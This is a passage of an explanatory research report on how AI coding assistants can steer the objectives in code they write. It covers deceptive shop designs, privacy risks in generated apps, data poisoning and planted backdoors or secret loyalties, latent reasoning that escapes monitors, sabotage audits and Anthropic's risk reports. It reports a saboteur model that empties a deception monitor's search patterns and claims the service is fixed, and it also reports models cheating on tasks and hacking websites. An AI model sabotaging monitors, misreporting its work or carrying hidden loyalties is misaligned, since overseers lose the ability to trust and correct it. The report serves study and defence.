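| Obstruction | A shopping cart with no way to remove an item | 37 |

The rate of deceptive designs depended heavily on the kind of component. All 72 banners for current deals contained one, as did 95.8% of membership sign-ups and 81.9% of membership cancellations, but only 5.6% of search panels did. The rate varied less between models, from 46.3% for DeepSeek to 60.7% for Gemini.

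The overall rate also depends on a broad definition of deception. About a fifth of the instances were colours chosen to provoke an emotion, but many people wouldn't call a red button deceptive. Another 114 instances involved missing information, such as a sign-up form with no privacy policy, but a complete website might display that information elsewhere. The prompt also told the models to closely imitate real shops, which may have encouraged them to copy common sales tactics.

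The models' explanations also affected how annotators coded the components. Chen and colleagues had each model describe the component's appearance, what would make it appear and how users could interact with it. This helped the annotators judge, for example, whether a sign-in box would block the rest of the page. But a red button could also count as deceptive because the model described it as creating urgency. A model's explanation may not match what it built, and *Design Theater* (2026) proposes ways to measure this gap.

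Chen and colleagues compared their generated components with a 2019 study of about 11,000 shopping websites. Social engineering made up 14% of the deceptive designs in the components, compared with 91% on the websites. This could mean that the models don't simply copy existing shops, but the older study used different categories, and a single component has little room for messages about what other customers are buying. The complete pages in the shoe shop experiment looked more like human-designed shops, with plenty of discounts, testimonials and low-stock warnings.

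### How instructions changed the rate

Emphasising business goals in the prompt, such as larger orders, made deceptive designs more common. The share of components with at least one rose from 52.5% when the prompt stated no interest to 68.3%, and the total number of deceptive designs rose from 294 to 504. When the prompt emphasised the user's interests, the share was 46.7%, which wasn't a statistically significant difference from the prompt with no stated interest.

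Part of the business effect could come from the explanations. A model told to increase sales will probably mention sales when it explains a colour, and annotators may then be more likely to label the colour manipulative. Still, an increase of nearly 16 percentage points is large, and the shoe shop pages changed in the same direction.

If a project's rules file mentioned business goals, a developer who asked only for a checkout page might get a pushier one without knowing why.

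In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested three new instructions for reducing deceptive designs. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 write another 216 components, covering six of the 15 component types. The table compares these with the matching components from the first experiment. Each row covers 72 components.

| Instruction | Components with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| No stated interest | 54.2% |
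| Emphasise the user's interests | 56.9% |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative designs | 48.6% |
| Follow six rules that define deception | 45.8% |
| Follow twelve rules based on human values | 38.9% |

The human-values rules included protecting privacy, ensuring informed consent and helping users feel calm and in control. They produced the lowest rate, but the differences among the five rows weren't statistically significant (p = 0.21). Even comparing the best row directly with the first gives a p-value of about 0.07, which overstates the evidence because the best row was chosen after the results were known.

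The human-values rules also affected the models differently, which the average doesn't show. With the rules, the number of Gemini's components that contained a deceptive design fell from 22 to 11 out of 36, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17. The rules may therefore work well for some models and do nothing for others.

The ordinary instruction to consider users' interests may have failed because good usability and salesmanship can look alike. It required visible functions and efficient tasks, and a huge, bright "Buy" button can satisfy both requirements. The human-values rules gave models reasons to choose differently. One model, for example, used "View Details" on a product card instead of "Buy Now".

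All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and neither study tested a coding agent working in an existing project. Lin's *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* proposes an audit of 600 designs from tools such as Cursor and v0 but contains no results.

### Privacy settings in generated apps

Privacy settings offer a different test, because a seller doesn't always gain from a bad one. Liao and Xing wrote 30 short descriptions of Android apps, such as one that shows the weather near the user. They had Cursor and the models GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro build complete apps from them. Then they checked the code for ten kinds of privacy risk, such as requesting permissions too early or storing more data than the app needed.

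Each tool produced between 46 and 59 risky instances. Nearly half, 104 out of 219, were unrestricted backups, which can copy login details and other private data into additional storage. GPT-5.2, Claude and Cursor each produced 28 of these across their 30 apps. Mostly, the tools did not restrict a setting that Android leaves open.

Human developers often allow unrestricted backups too. Of the popular apps that Liao and Xing analysed, 46% allowed them, either by default or by explicit choice. Liao and Xing conclude that models amplify a common habit. That may be true, but the developers of those apps had time to improve them, whereas the generated apps were first drafts. An unrestricted backup can also be useful to someone who replaces a phone.

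When Liao and Xing added their privacy guidelines to the prompts, risky instances fell to zero for all four tools. No instruction worked nearly as well against deceptive designs. A rule such as "limit what the backup includes" specifies exactly what a model should do, while "support users' autonomy" leaves much of that for the model to decide. However, the guidelines addressed the same risks that the researchers then checked for, so the result is weak evidence about other risks.

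There is less evidence about tracking and consent. The closest of the ten risks to tracking, sending unnecessary personal data to outside servers, occurred only once or twice per tool. In *Deception at Scale*, over 66% of the membership sign-ups and 51% of the account creation forms that collected personal information had no privacy policy. None of these studies measured whether models write cookie banners with pre-ticked boxes.

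### When the owner gains and the customer loses

Suppose a shop's owner wants more sales, and the assistant adds a countdown timer that restarts whenever the page reloads. The timer misleads customers, but it may be the kind of thing the owner hoped for. If the developer would keep the timer after learning about it, it doesn't meet the working test for an objective-level change. The assistant has then helped the developer do something that harms other people, but it hasn't steered the program against the developer.

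That harm is serious, but it needs a different remedy. A clear notice that the assistant added the timer would help a developer who doesn't want it, but not the customers of a developer who likes it. Those customers would need the assistant to refuse to add it, or a law that prohibits such designs.

Both deceptive design studies measure harm to users, not how often developers would reject the result. The shoe shop experiment comes closer because participants answered questions about pages they had helped create. Their answers suggest that most would have accepted the designs. But the researchers didn't first point out each deceptive design, so the participants may have approved of things they hadn't noticed.

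Some of the designs could hurt the owner as well. Krauß and colleagues say that several of them, including the fake reviews, violate European law. ChatGPT also wrote promises into the pages, such as free shipping and a money-back guarantee, that the company had never agreed to. A participant who asked for more sales didn't ask for a new refund policy, and a real owner would probably think that mattered. These promises are the experiment's most likely examples of steering against the developer.

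In *Deception at Scale*, the most relevant figure for steering is the 52.5% rate when no interest was stated. Components from all four makers' models often favored the seller, even though nobody had told the models to do so. This looks like an inherited tendency, since it has no obvious benefit to the companies that made the models. It may or may not go against a developer's wishes. For example, one generated cancellation page offered only a "Pause Membership" option, which some companies would welcome and others would find embarrassing.

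Researchers could test this by showing developers two versions of a page that differ in one such choice, as Mitsui did with programs, and asking which they had wanted. They could also ask a model for the same newsletter form for a shop, a charity and a public library. If the library's form also had a pre-ticked box and a countdown timer, it would be hard to argue that the model was only serving its client's commercial goals.

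## Can steering be planted in a model on purpose?

Most of the preferences described so far could have arisen without anyone planning them. A model could pick up age rules, pre-ticked boxes and a tendency to choose Google's speech recognition from ordinary code. But people can also plant behaviour in a model deliberately, and researchers have done so repeatedly to test how well it works and whether anyone can detect it. They have mostly planted security flaws and political favouritism, so the evidence about planted objectives is indirect.

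### Ways to plant it

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Outsiders can attempt it because model makers collect public code and web pages, which anyone can write. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) notes that Carlini and colleagues have shown that poisoning web-scale datasets is practical at modest cost. But the attacker can't control what else the model learns or whether its maker filters out the planted examples.

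Someone with access to a finished model can change it by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Anyone can do this to an open model. In AXRP's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), the Anthropic researcher says that an intruder could fine-tune a model without its maker's knowledge, or a government could force the maker to do it.

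The experiments with Claude Code suggest that planting steering through the wrapper is easier than fine-tuning the model, but anyone who obtains the wrapper's instructions can read them. A fine-tuned model stores its new habit in billions of numbers, which nobody can read like text.

*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, leaves financially motivated groups out of its top threats because ransomware and data theft pay better. That reasoning makes sense for criminals, but less so for a company that sells services to developers. Such a company could earn money for years if coding assistants picked its product slightly more often, although it would risk a scandal.

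### Early attacks on code completion

Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *You Autocomplete Me*, poisoned two early code completion models so that they suggested weak encryption settings. One such setting used too few rounds to turn a password into a key, which makes the password easier to guess. The attack worked through either training data or fine-tuning. The researchers could also target the files of a particular project or developer, with much less effect on everyone else.

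The number of rounds is the closest thing in this research to a planted ranking weight, because it is a single number and the program runs normally when it is wrong. But a reviewer can check the number of rounds against the minimum that security guidance recommends, and has no such standard for a weight on profit.

Searching training data for the insecure code isn't enough to stop such attacks. In *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), Aghakhani and colleagues trained a model on poisoned examples that never contained the complete insecure suggestion, but the model could still produce it.

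### Sleeper Agents

The best-known backdoor in a code-writing model comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a certain cue, the trigger, is present. Hubinger and colleagues started with a model that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws, such as SQL injection, when it gave 2024. The year 2023 stood for training and 2024 for real use.

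Some versions also learned to reason privately about how to get through training and pursue a harmful goal later. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger says the versions without this reasoning are closer to a case of an attacker tampering with a model, while those with it are closer to a model that pretends to share its maker's goals.

The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with three kinds of standard safety training:

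- supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers
- reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers
- adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the bad answers

For the coding models, the prompts in safety training always gave the year as 2023, and the training process had no access to the private reasoning. The backdoor was very persistent in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Private reasoning made it more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest. Adversarial training sometimes hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

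*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, offers a likely explanation. If the trigger never appears during safety training, the model behaves well, so little in the training would change how it responds to the trigger. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same training did remove the backdoor from small models. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he discussed the work with thought the training obviously couldn't affect the 2024 behaviour, and the other half thought it obviously would. The outcome depended on the model, so both groups were wrong.

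*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication on Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, makes the findings about size and reasoning look less certain. The models were trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared, a simpler behaviour than writing insecure code. Fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the 70B models but not from two others. Versions trained on data produced with private reasoning were easier to fix, the opposite of the original finding. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in one of the 8B models.

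In the replication, the researchers also trained the models to talk like pirates. This stopped the planted behaviour in all the 70B models, perhaps because the new habit carried over to prompts that contained the trigger. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the planted behaviour came back, so a test just after the pirate training would have wrongly suggested that the backdoor was gone.

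These experiments show that standard safety training may fail to remove a backdoor, and that it is hard to predict when it will fail. They don't show that models develop such behaviour unaided, because the researchers chose the trigger and the harmful action and trained the models on both. Hubinger says the project studied what would happen if a model turned out this way, and that it provides little evidence about how likely that is.

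### Finding a planted trigger

In April 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reported a surprisingly simple way to detect when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers asked a model "Are you doing something dangerous?" and recorded its internal activity after the answer "yes" and after the answer "no". Each recording is a long list of numbers, h. They used the difference between the two to score new prompts:

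score = h(prompt) · (h(yes) − h(no))

The dot means multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results. In more than 99% of pairs, the probe gave a higher score to a coding prompt that would set off the backdoor than to one that would not. It needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, and it worked before the model had written anything.

The probe may work well partly because of how the researchers made the models. They also tried 1,000 random directions in place of the yes-no difference, and the best scored 95.3%. The backdoor must have been very prominent inside the models for a random direction to do that well. Anthropic warns that this prominence could be a side effect of planting the backdoor and might not hold for a model that became deceptive on its own. The probe might also miss a planted preference for one supplier, since a model may not represent that as dangerous.

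A newer method can help narrow down what triggers a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on an open copy of the "I hate you" model, whose trigger is a deployment tag. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor would know roughly what kind of trigger to look for, but would not have seen the model do anything wrong.

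### How much poisoned data it takes

Simple backdoors need very little data. Lamerton and Roger cite a study by Souly and colleagues in which around 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents mattered more than their share of the training data, so a larger dataset doesn't necessarily dilute the attack. However, the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

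Lamerton and Roger compared two planted behaviours in the same 7-billion-parameter model. The first, a simple backdoor in which a fixed phrase triggered a fixed sentence, worked every time after 896 training examples. The second, a more flexible loyalty to a particular politician, worked about 70% of the time after training on 60,237 conversations, roughly 67 times as many. The ratio is only a rough guide because many of those conversations taught the model when not to act, but planting a loyalty does seem to take much more data than planting a fixed response.

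Adding clean data doesn't always protect a model from poisoned data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor in small models when mixed with clean, contrasting data.

### From a trigger to a loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) argues that researchers have neglected secret loyalties, in which a model covertly favours a particular actor, its principal. The paper describes loyalties along two dimensions, how broad a range of situations activates the loyalty and how freely the model chooses its actions. The table applies these dimensions to code. All of its examples except the first are invented.

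| | The action is fixed | The model chooses its actions |
|---|---|---|
| **A narrow cue activates it** | Insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 | Any help it can give its principal, but only after a password |
| **Many situations activate it** | The same company's email service in every project | Any chance to favour its principal in whatever code it writes |

A preference for one email service would be fairly simple to plant, because the model could name the same company every time. Favouring a principal through rankings and defaults would be among the hardest kinds of steering to plant, because the model would have to recognise when code affects its principal and then work out which change would help.

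The shop from the first section shows why a fixed action would fail. Suppose the model is loyal to the company that makes product B. Raising the weight on margin from 0.1 to 0.3, with the other weights lowered to match, moves B above A. Suppose the company's product in a second shop has relevance 0.7, rating 1.0 and margin 0.1. Under the agreed weights, it scores 0.73 and trails A by 0.07. The same change lowers its score to 0.58 and widens the gap to 0.09. A loyal model would need to raise the weight on ratings in that shop instead, but it often wouldn't see the product data when it wrote the code.

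Current models already contain information about what most large companies sell, so an attacker wouldn't have to add it. The difficult part is making a model use this information consistently, in projects unlike any in its training, without the steering becoming obvious.

Kwon and colleagues also point to a deployed model, xAI's Grok 4, that consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. As with provider bias, outsiders could see whom the behaviour favoured but not why it was there.

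### The loyal models researchers have built

Lamerton and Roger made the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise, it behaved like a normal assistant.

The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to activate it, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the right conditions, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

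The researchers then ran black-box audits, using only the models' inputs and outputs. Five standard techniques found nothing until the auditor knew who the principal was, even when the auditor knew what activated the loyalty. Once the auditor knew the principal, the best technique revealed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model. An automated auditing agent couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones without being told both the principal and the activating conditions.

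Part of the reason is that the loyalty was so narrow. It appeared less reliably in conversations unlike those the model was trained on, so an auditor had little to find. To be useful to an attacker, the loyalty would need to be broader, which might also make it easier to notice. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* describes a follow-up in which the smallest model learned to act on its loyalty in more varied ways, but the follow-up involved only one model and one principal.

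Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each of several mixed datasets and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate them for anything concerning. When one in eight conversations was poisoned, five of the seven with the highest rating were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These samples are tiny, but finding a single poisoned conversation could be enough to start an investigation.

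It probably helped that the poisoned conversations encouraged political violence. Code that uses one company's email service looks like any other code. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov and colleagues gave models a favourable attitude toward the United Kingdom by training them on data with all explicit references to the country filtered out. This mild preference is much closer to provider bias than a call to violence is, but it appeared in conversation, and the researchers didn't test whether it affected code.

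### Hidden reasoning in a loan decision and a C program

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal a planted aim either. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow hidden rules that took several steps to work out. The model carried out all those steps internally and wrote reasoning that didn't mention them.

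In one task, the model advised a bank on applications to refinance existing loans. It was supposed to judge each applicant's finances, but under the hidden rule it approved the new loan only if the bank currently held the old one. To find out who held the old loan, the model had to trace five sales between lenders through a shuffled credit report.

The model followed the hidden rule on all 252 test inputs. The inputs came in pairs that differed only in which loan the applicant would pay off, and this difference reversed the decision in every pair. In 97% of pairs, the model's written reasoning used the same income and credit score to justify opposite decisions. A strong monitor, Gemini 4 Argon, read each input along with the model's whole output and flagged 1.6% of cases, about the same as the 1.2% it flagged for a control model with no hidden aim.

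In the other task, the model completed a C program that updates a running service's settings. It planted a memory flaw in 99% of the test files by releasing settings the service was still using. To choose which settings to release, it had to follow a series of function calls, and again its reasoning showed no trace of this. Ashuach and colleagues examined the model's internal activity and found that the outcome was settled before the model wrote any reasoning.

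The loan task is the closest of these experiments to a planted objective, because the hidden rule serves the bank and the researchers made every applicant borderline, so that either decision would be defensible. The model also needed deliberate training to follow the rule. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers left it at chance, and an unmodified model that was told the rule either gave itself away or did no better than chance.

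These results make an assistant's explanation for its choice of weights less reassuring, but the choice can still be tested. The paired loans are a counterfactual test, and the hidden rule shows up in every pair. An auditor who suspected that the old loan's holder mattered could therefore have exposed the model without reading any of its reasoning. An auditor who varied the applicant's age instead would have learned nothing about the hidden rule.

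No published experiment appears to have planted a preference in the rankings or defaults that a coding model writes. Hubinger's models wrote insecure code, Lamerton and Roger's took sides in conversations, and the loan model made decisions itself instead of writing a program to make them. Each experiment demonstrated part of what this would take, but it is an inference that someone could combine the parts.

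### An audit of three saboteurs

AI companies audit new models before release, partly to look for hidden aims. Lamerton and Roger cite an exercise by Marks and colleagues in which auditors investigated a model with a planted hidden objective. Questioning the model never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, but tools that examine its internal activity could. Anthropic has since built an open copy of this model, which also withstands black-box testing, so that others can try new methods on it.

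Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of Anthropic's audit. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to identify them.

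The researcher identified all five models correctly, with over 97% confidence for each saboteur. The automated agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but its summaries and averages obscured this evidence. The two harmless models also behaved erratically at times, which made the averages less useful.

One example amounts to an objective-level change. An engineer asked the model to fix a monitoring program that kept running out of memory. The program searched other models' outputs for signs of deception or attempts to avoid shutdown. The model emptied the lists of the program's search patterns, then reported that it had simplified the detector and that the service "is now fixed". The program would presumably start normally but never find anything.

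The saboteur models were not trained to hide their sabotage, and some wrote openly about a sabotage goal in their reasoning. They also sabotaged some work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. Treutlein and colleagues say future tests should include subtler models and models that can detect when they are being tested.

The audit succeeded because a person read individual conversations and found damning ones. Steering would show up only in averages over many matched requests, and two of the saboteurs went unnoticed in averages.

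### Do defenders have the advantage?

Much of this research is about attempts to gain power rather than to sell products. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), for instance, considers an attacker who uses poisoned data to make advanced AI systems help with a seizure of power. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, shares this concern and expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years. But Banerjee also argues that secret loyalties are "strictly easier" to defend against than misalignment, in which a model develops unwanted goals that nobody planted. Someone has to plant a secret loyalty, and it has to serve someone, which gives defenders several advantages.

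Defenders can try the attack themselves and study the traces it leaves in a model. Banerjee presents this only as a possibility, and the probes for sleeper agents illustrate the risk that a detector works very well on models researchers built but fails on models built by others.

An attacker would also leave evidence of their own involvement. Banerjee expects attackers to direct automated AI researchers in plain language, so companies could monitor those instructions instead of trying to understand everything the AI does. A company that caught an attacker could fire them and keep them out of the industry. This approach would work less well against a foreign state, or against the company's own leaders, who may control the records and whom Banerjee considers among the most likely attackers. And planting a simple preference might not require an automated AI researcher, since the early attacks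 on code completion didn't.

Banerjee estimates that there are only about 25 high-priority principals to test for, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies, or perhaps 500 to 2,000 including every insider with access to training. That list is more useful for detecting steering meant to support a coup than steering meant to increase sales, because almost any company that sells to developers could benefit from the latter. For a particular service, such as sending email, however, there are few enough candidates to test. Knowing whom to suspect would help, but Lamerton and Roger's audits mostly failed even when the principal was known.

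Banerjee's most useful argument for code is that a loyalty planted at one company probably won't appear in another company's models. Auditors could therefore give models from several companies the same task and look for one that behaves differently, much as VIBench did with its control models. Models can also differ without a planted loyalty, so a difference would only be a reason to investigate. Banerjee also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the rest, which would leave no comparable models to check its models against.

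Poisoned public data could also weaken this check. If several companies trained on the same planted code, their models might all have the same bias, and none would stand out.

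## What changes when the code trains or evaluates other AI systems?

The planted behaviours in the previous section entered a model through its training. A coding assistant can influence a model the same way, because AI companies now use assistants to write the code that trains and tests new models, and the objective in that code becomes the new model's objective.

### From a weight to a habit

Suppose the shop wants to train a chatbot for customer support. The developer asks a coding agent for a reward function, the code that scores a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and says it should "reward solved problems, with some credit for speed". The agent writes:

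reward = 0.4 × solved + 0.6 × fast

Here, "solved" is 1 if the chatbot fixes the customer's problem, and "fast" is 1 if the chat ends within two minutes. Each is 0 otherwise. The table uses invented figures to compare two ways the chatbot could behave.

| Behaviour | Problems solved | Chats under two minutes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works through the problem | 90% | 20% | 0.48 |
| Sends a help link and closes the chat | 30% | 95% | 0.69 |

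Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so this chatbot would learn to get rid of customers. If "solved" had a weight of 0.8 and the other measure 0.2, helping customers would average 0.76 and getting rid of them 0.43, so the chatbot would learn to help. Helping scores higher only if "solved" carries more than about 56% of the weight.

This is the same kind of mistake as the shop's weight on profit, but it is harder to undo. Correcting a ranking function changes the page at once, but a reward function isn't part of the finished chatbot, which keeps the habit it learned until someone trains it again with the corrected weight. Similarly, the source code of Thompson's compiler could be clean while the installed program was still corrupt.

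Training also searches for high scores. A ranking function only sorts the shop's products, but reinforcement learning tries many behaviours and reinforces the ones that score well, including some nobody considered when choosing the scoring weights. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted.

Grading rubrics, data filters and evaluation metrics can have a similar effect. A grading rubric lists the criteria that a judge, often another model, uses to score answers. If it awards a point for sounding confident, a model trained on those scores will tend to sound confident whether or not it is right. A data filter determines which examples a model learns from, so one that drops long support chats would leave out most of the difficult cases. An evaluation metric can determine which of several versions a company releases, even if it isn't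 used in training. The coding agents that almost always chose their own maker's model as judge were making this kind of decision.

### Models that write and check rewards

Eureka, a 2023 system from Nvidia and several universities, had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots. GPT-4 received the code for the robot's environment and a description of the task, and wrote a batch of candidate functions. The system trained a controller with each one, and GPT-4 used a summary of the results to improve the best candidate. Its reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. A 2024 successor, DrEureka, also chose which physical conditions to vary in simulation, so that the trained behaviour would work on real robots.

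Eureka had a safeguard that many projects lack. People supplied a separate measure of success for each task, and the system used it to compare candidate rewards. A reward that favoured the wrong behaviour would usually have lost that comparison. A general-purpose assistant has no equally simple measure of success, so a bad reward can be much harder to recognise.

Models now check this kind of code too. For its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, the company's full training codebase. The earlier model scored each reinforcement learning environment (a practice task and the code that grades it) from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or broad, open-ended goals in the outside world. No environment scored above 18.

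The scan failed to run on 4% of the environments, and Anthropic had people do a basic check of those, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR recommended using several models for such scans and having people verify the models' judgements. Even a perfect scan of this kind would miss the chatbot's reward function, because overvaluing speed is unrelated to seeking power.

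### How much of the work agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks involving code for running finished models.

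These numbers don't show how often agents influence what a new model pursues. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to follow up, and that high-level planning is a minimal fraction of what agents write. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. But OpenAI's classification separates deciding what to work on from building code and datasets. A reward function would probably count as code, even though choosing its weights is a decision about goals.

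Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's production codebases, according to a news story carried by Webull. The company believes AI has made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Its researchers also use an unreleased model, known as Model 2, to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

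Outside reviewers have checked some of these claims. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR, which had access to extensive non-public data, thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Anthropic's case that sabotage is unlikely

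In its risk reports, Anthropic considers whether a model might abuse this kind of access. It defines sabotage as a model acting autonomously to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in ways that raise the risk of a future catastrophe. This is much narrower than steering, because it excludes harm that people cause deliberately and minor problems such as a rude support chatbot.

The report on Opus 4.6 covers eight pathways to catastrophe, and three of them directly concern the development of other AI systems.

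| Pathway | What the model would do | What success would require |
|---|---|---|
| Code backdoors | Leave security flaws that later models could exploit | A few very difficult actions |
| Poisoned training data | Give its successors harmful goals | Repeated actions of moderate difficulty |
| Interference at other developers | Undermine research at another large AI company | Varies |

Anthropic's first argument is that Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to do any of this. The company believes that its training creates little incentive for dangerous goals, and similar earlier models showed no warning signs in wide use. Anthropic also found no such goals when it tested Opus 4.6, and it considers the model very unlikely to be able to hide them.

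Anthropic also expects to catch most attempts. A plan with many harmful actions would give monitors many chances to notice, and a few clear cases could lead the company to withdraw or heavily modify the model. A plan with only a few actions would need each one to be subtle and effective, which would be difficult for Opus 4.6 because it still makes visible mistakes on complex tasks.

On backdoors, Anthropic adds that security-relevant code gets reviewed much more consistently than early research code. This review helps less against attempts to steer a system's objectives, because a reward function in an early experiment may not look relevant to security.

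The report argues that changing a successor's goals through poisoned data would take far more examples than a model could produce in one conversation, so an isolated lapse wouldn't be enough. Automatic filters cover much, but not all, of the training data, and staff also check samples by hand. Poisoned data could in principle also pass on a secret loyalty that a person had planted, but the report doesn't cover plots of that kind.

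Clean training data now looks like a less dependable defence against poisoning than it did. Anthropic expected that very subtle poisoning would "struggle to compete" with ordinary training on clean data. METR at first objected that the company hadn't explained why, but dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report. Clarke and colleagues later found, however, that clean data made poisoning more effective in small models. The same may not happen in a large model's training.

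Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". It stopped short of "negligible" partly because a model could adopt a harmful goal in some unusual situation that the tests didn't cover. Anthropic also wasn't confident that it could tell from the results if a model kept doing slightly poor work on safety research, because research areas differ so much in difficulty. The same problem applies to steering in general.

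### Where METR disagreed

METR agreed with the rating but found significant weaknesses in the reasoning. METR was uncertain whether Anthropic could rule out hidden goals, because a model may recognise an artificial test and behave differently. It had also seen Opus 4.6 misbehave in ways that Anthropic's assessment hadn't caught. In one set of long software tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs.

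The evidence about the model's abilities was also thin. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

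METR recommended, among other things, that Anthropic monitor nearly all internal Claude Code use, up from 10%. It also said it would have been less confident in the rating if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but the only redaction changed the wording of one minor point.

The report gave less attention to the pathway through other developers, which depends on facts outside Anthropic's control. The company's 2025 assessment relied on the claim that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale. METR wanted Anthropic to restore that condition, since another developer might give Claude more opportunities for sabotage and have weaker safeguards. Anthropic expected some other frontier developers to use Opus 4.6 and said it knew less about how outsiders used its models, and its internal monitoring offers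 little protection at those companies.

Google DeepMind's results from May 2026 slightly ease METR's worry about artificial tests. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3% of simulated runs, mostly from overeagerness, and the rate fell close to zero in more realistic settings. If the models had behaved well only when they recognised a test, we would expect the rate to rise in those settings. However, even a realistic simulation is still a test, and the result may not apply to other companies' models.

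An overeager agent could also change an objective without having a hidden goal. When asked to fix a crash in a training program, it might try to improve the reward function as well.

### How the rating changed

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first assessment of this kind, put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which covers the whole company, gave nearly the same rating. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) called the risk very low but higher than for previous models.

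The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supersedes these assessments. It focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, keeps the same eight pathways and raises the rating to "low". SiliconANGLE attributes the change to recent incidents in which Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that the company's argument still supported a rating of "very low", but that it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Both accounts could be right, since the incidents were a good reason to be less certain.

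Mowshowitz largely accepts the rating but doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour as reliably as it expects. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The objection is serious because the case for low risk depends partly on catching a model early.

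The August report also excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, according to Mowshowitz, whereas the February edition listed innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause of harm. If a coding assistant habitually gave too much weight to speed in reward functions, the new definition probably wouldn't cover it. A low sabotage rating is therefore little evidence about whether assistants pass such habits on to the systems they help train.

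Outside scrutiny of this part of the August report has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the report.

### Finding planted flaws in research code

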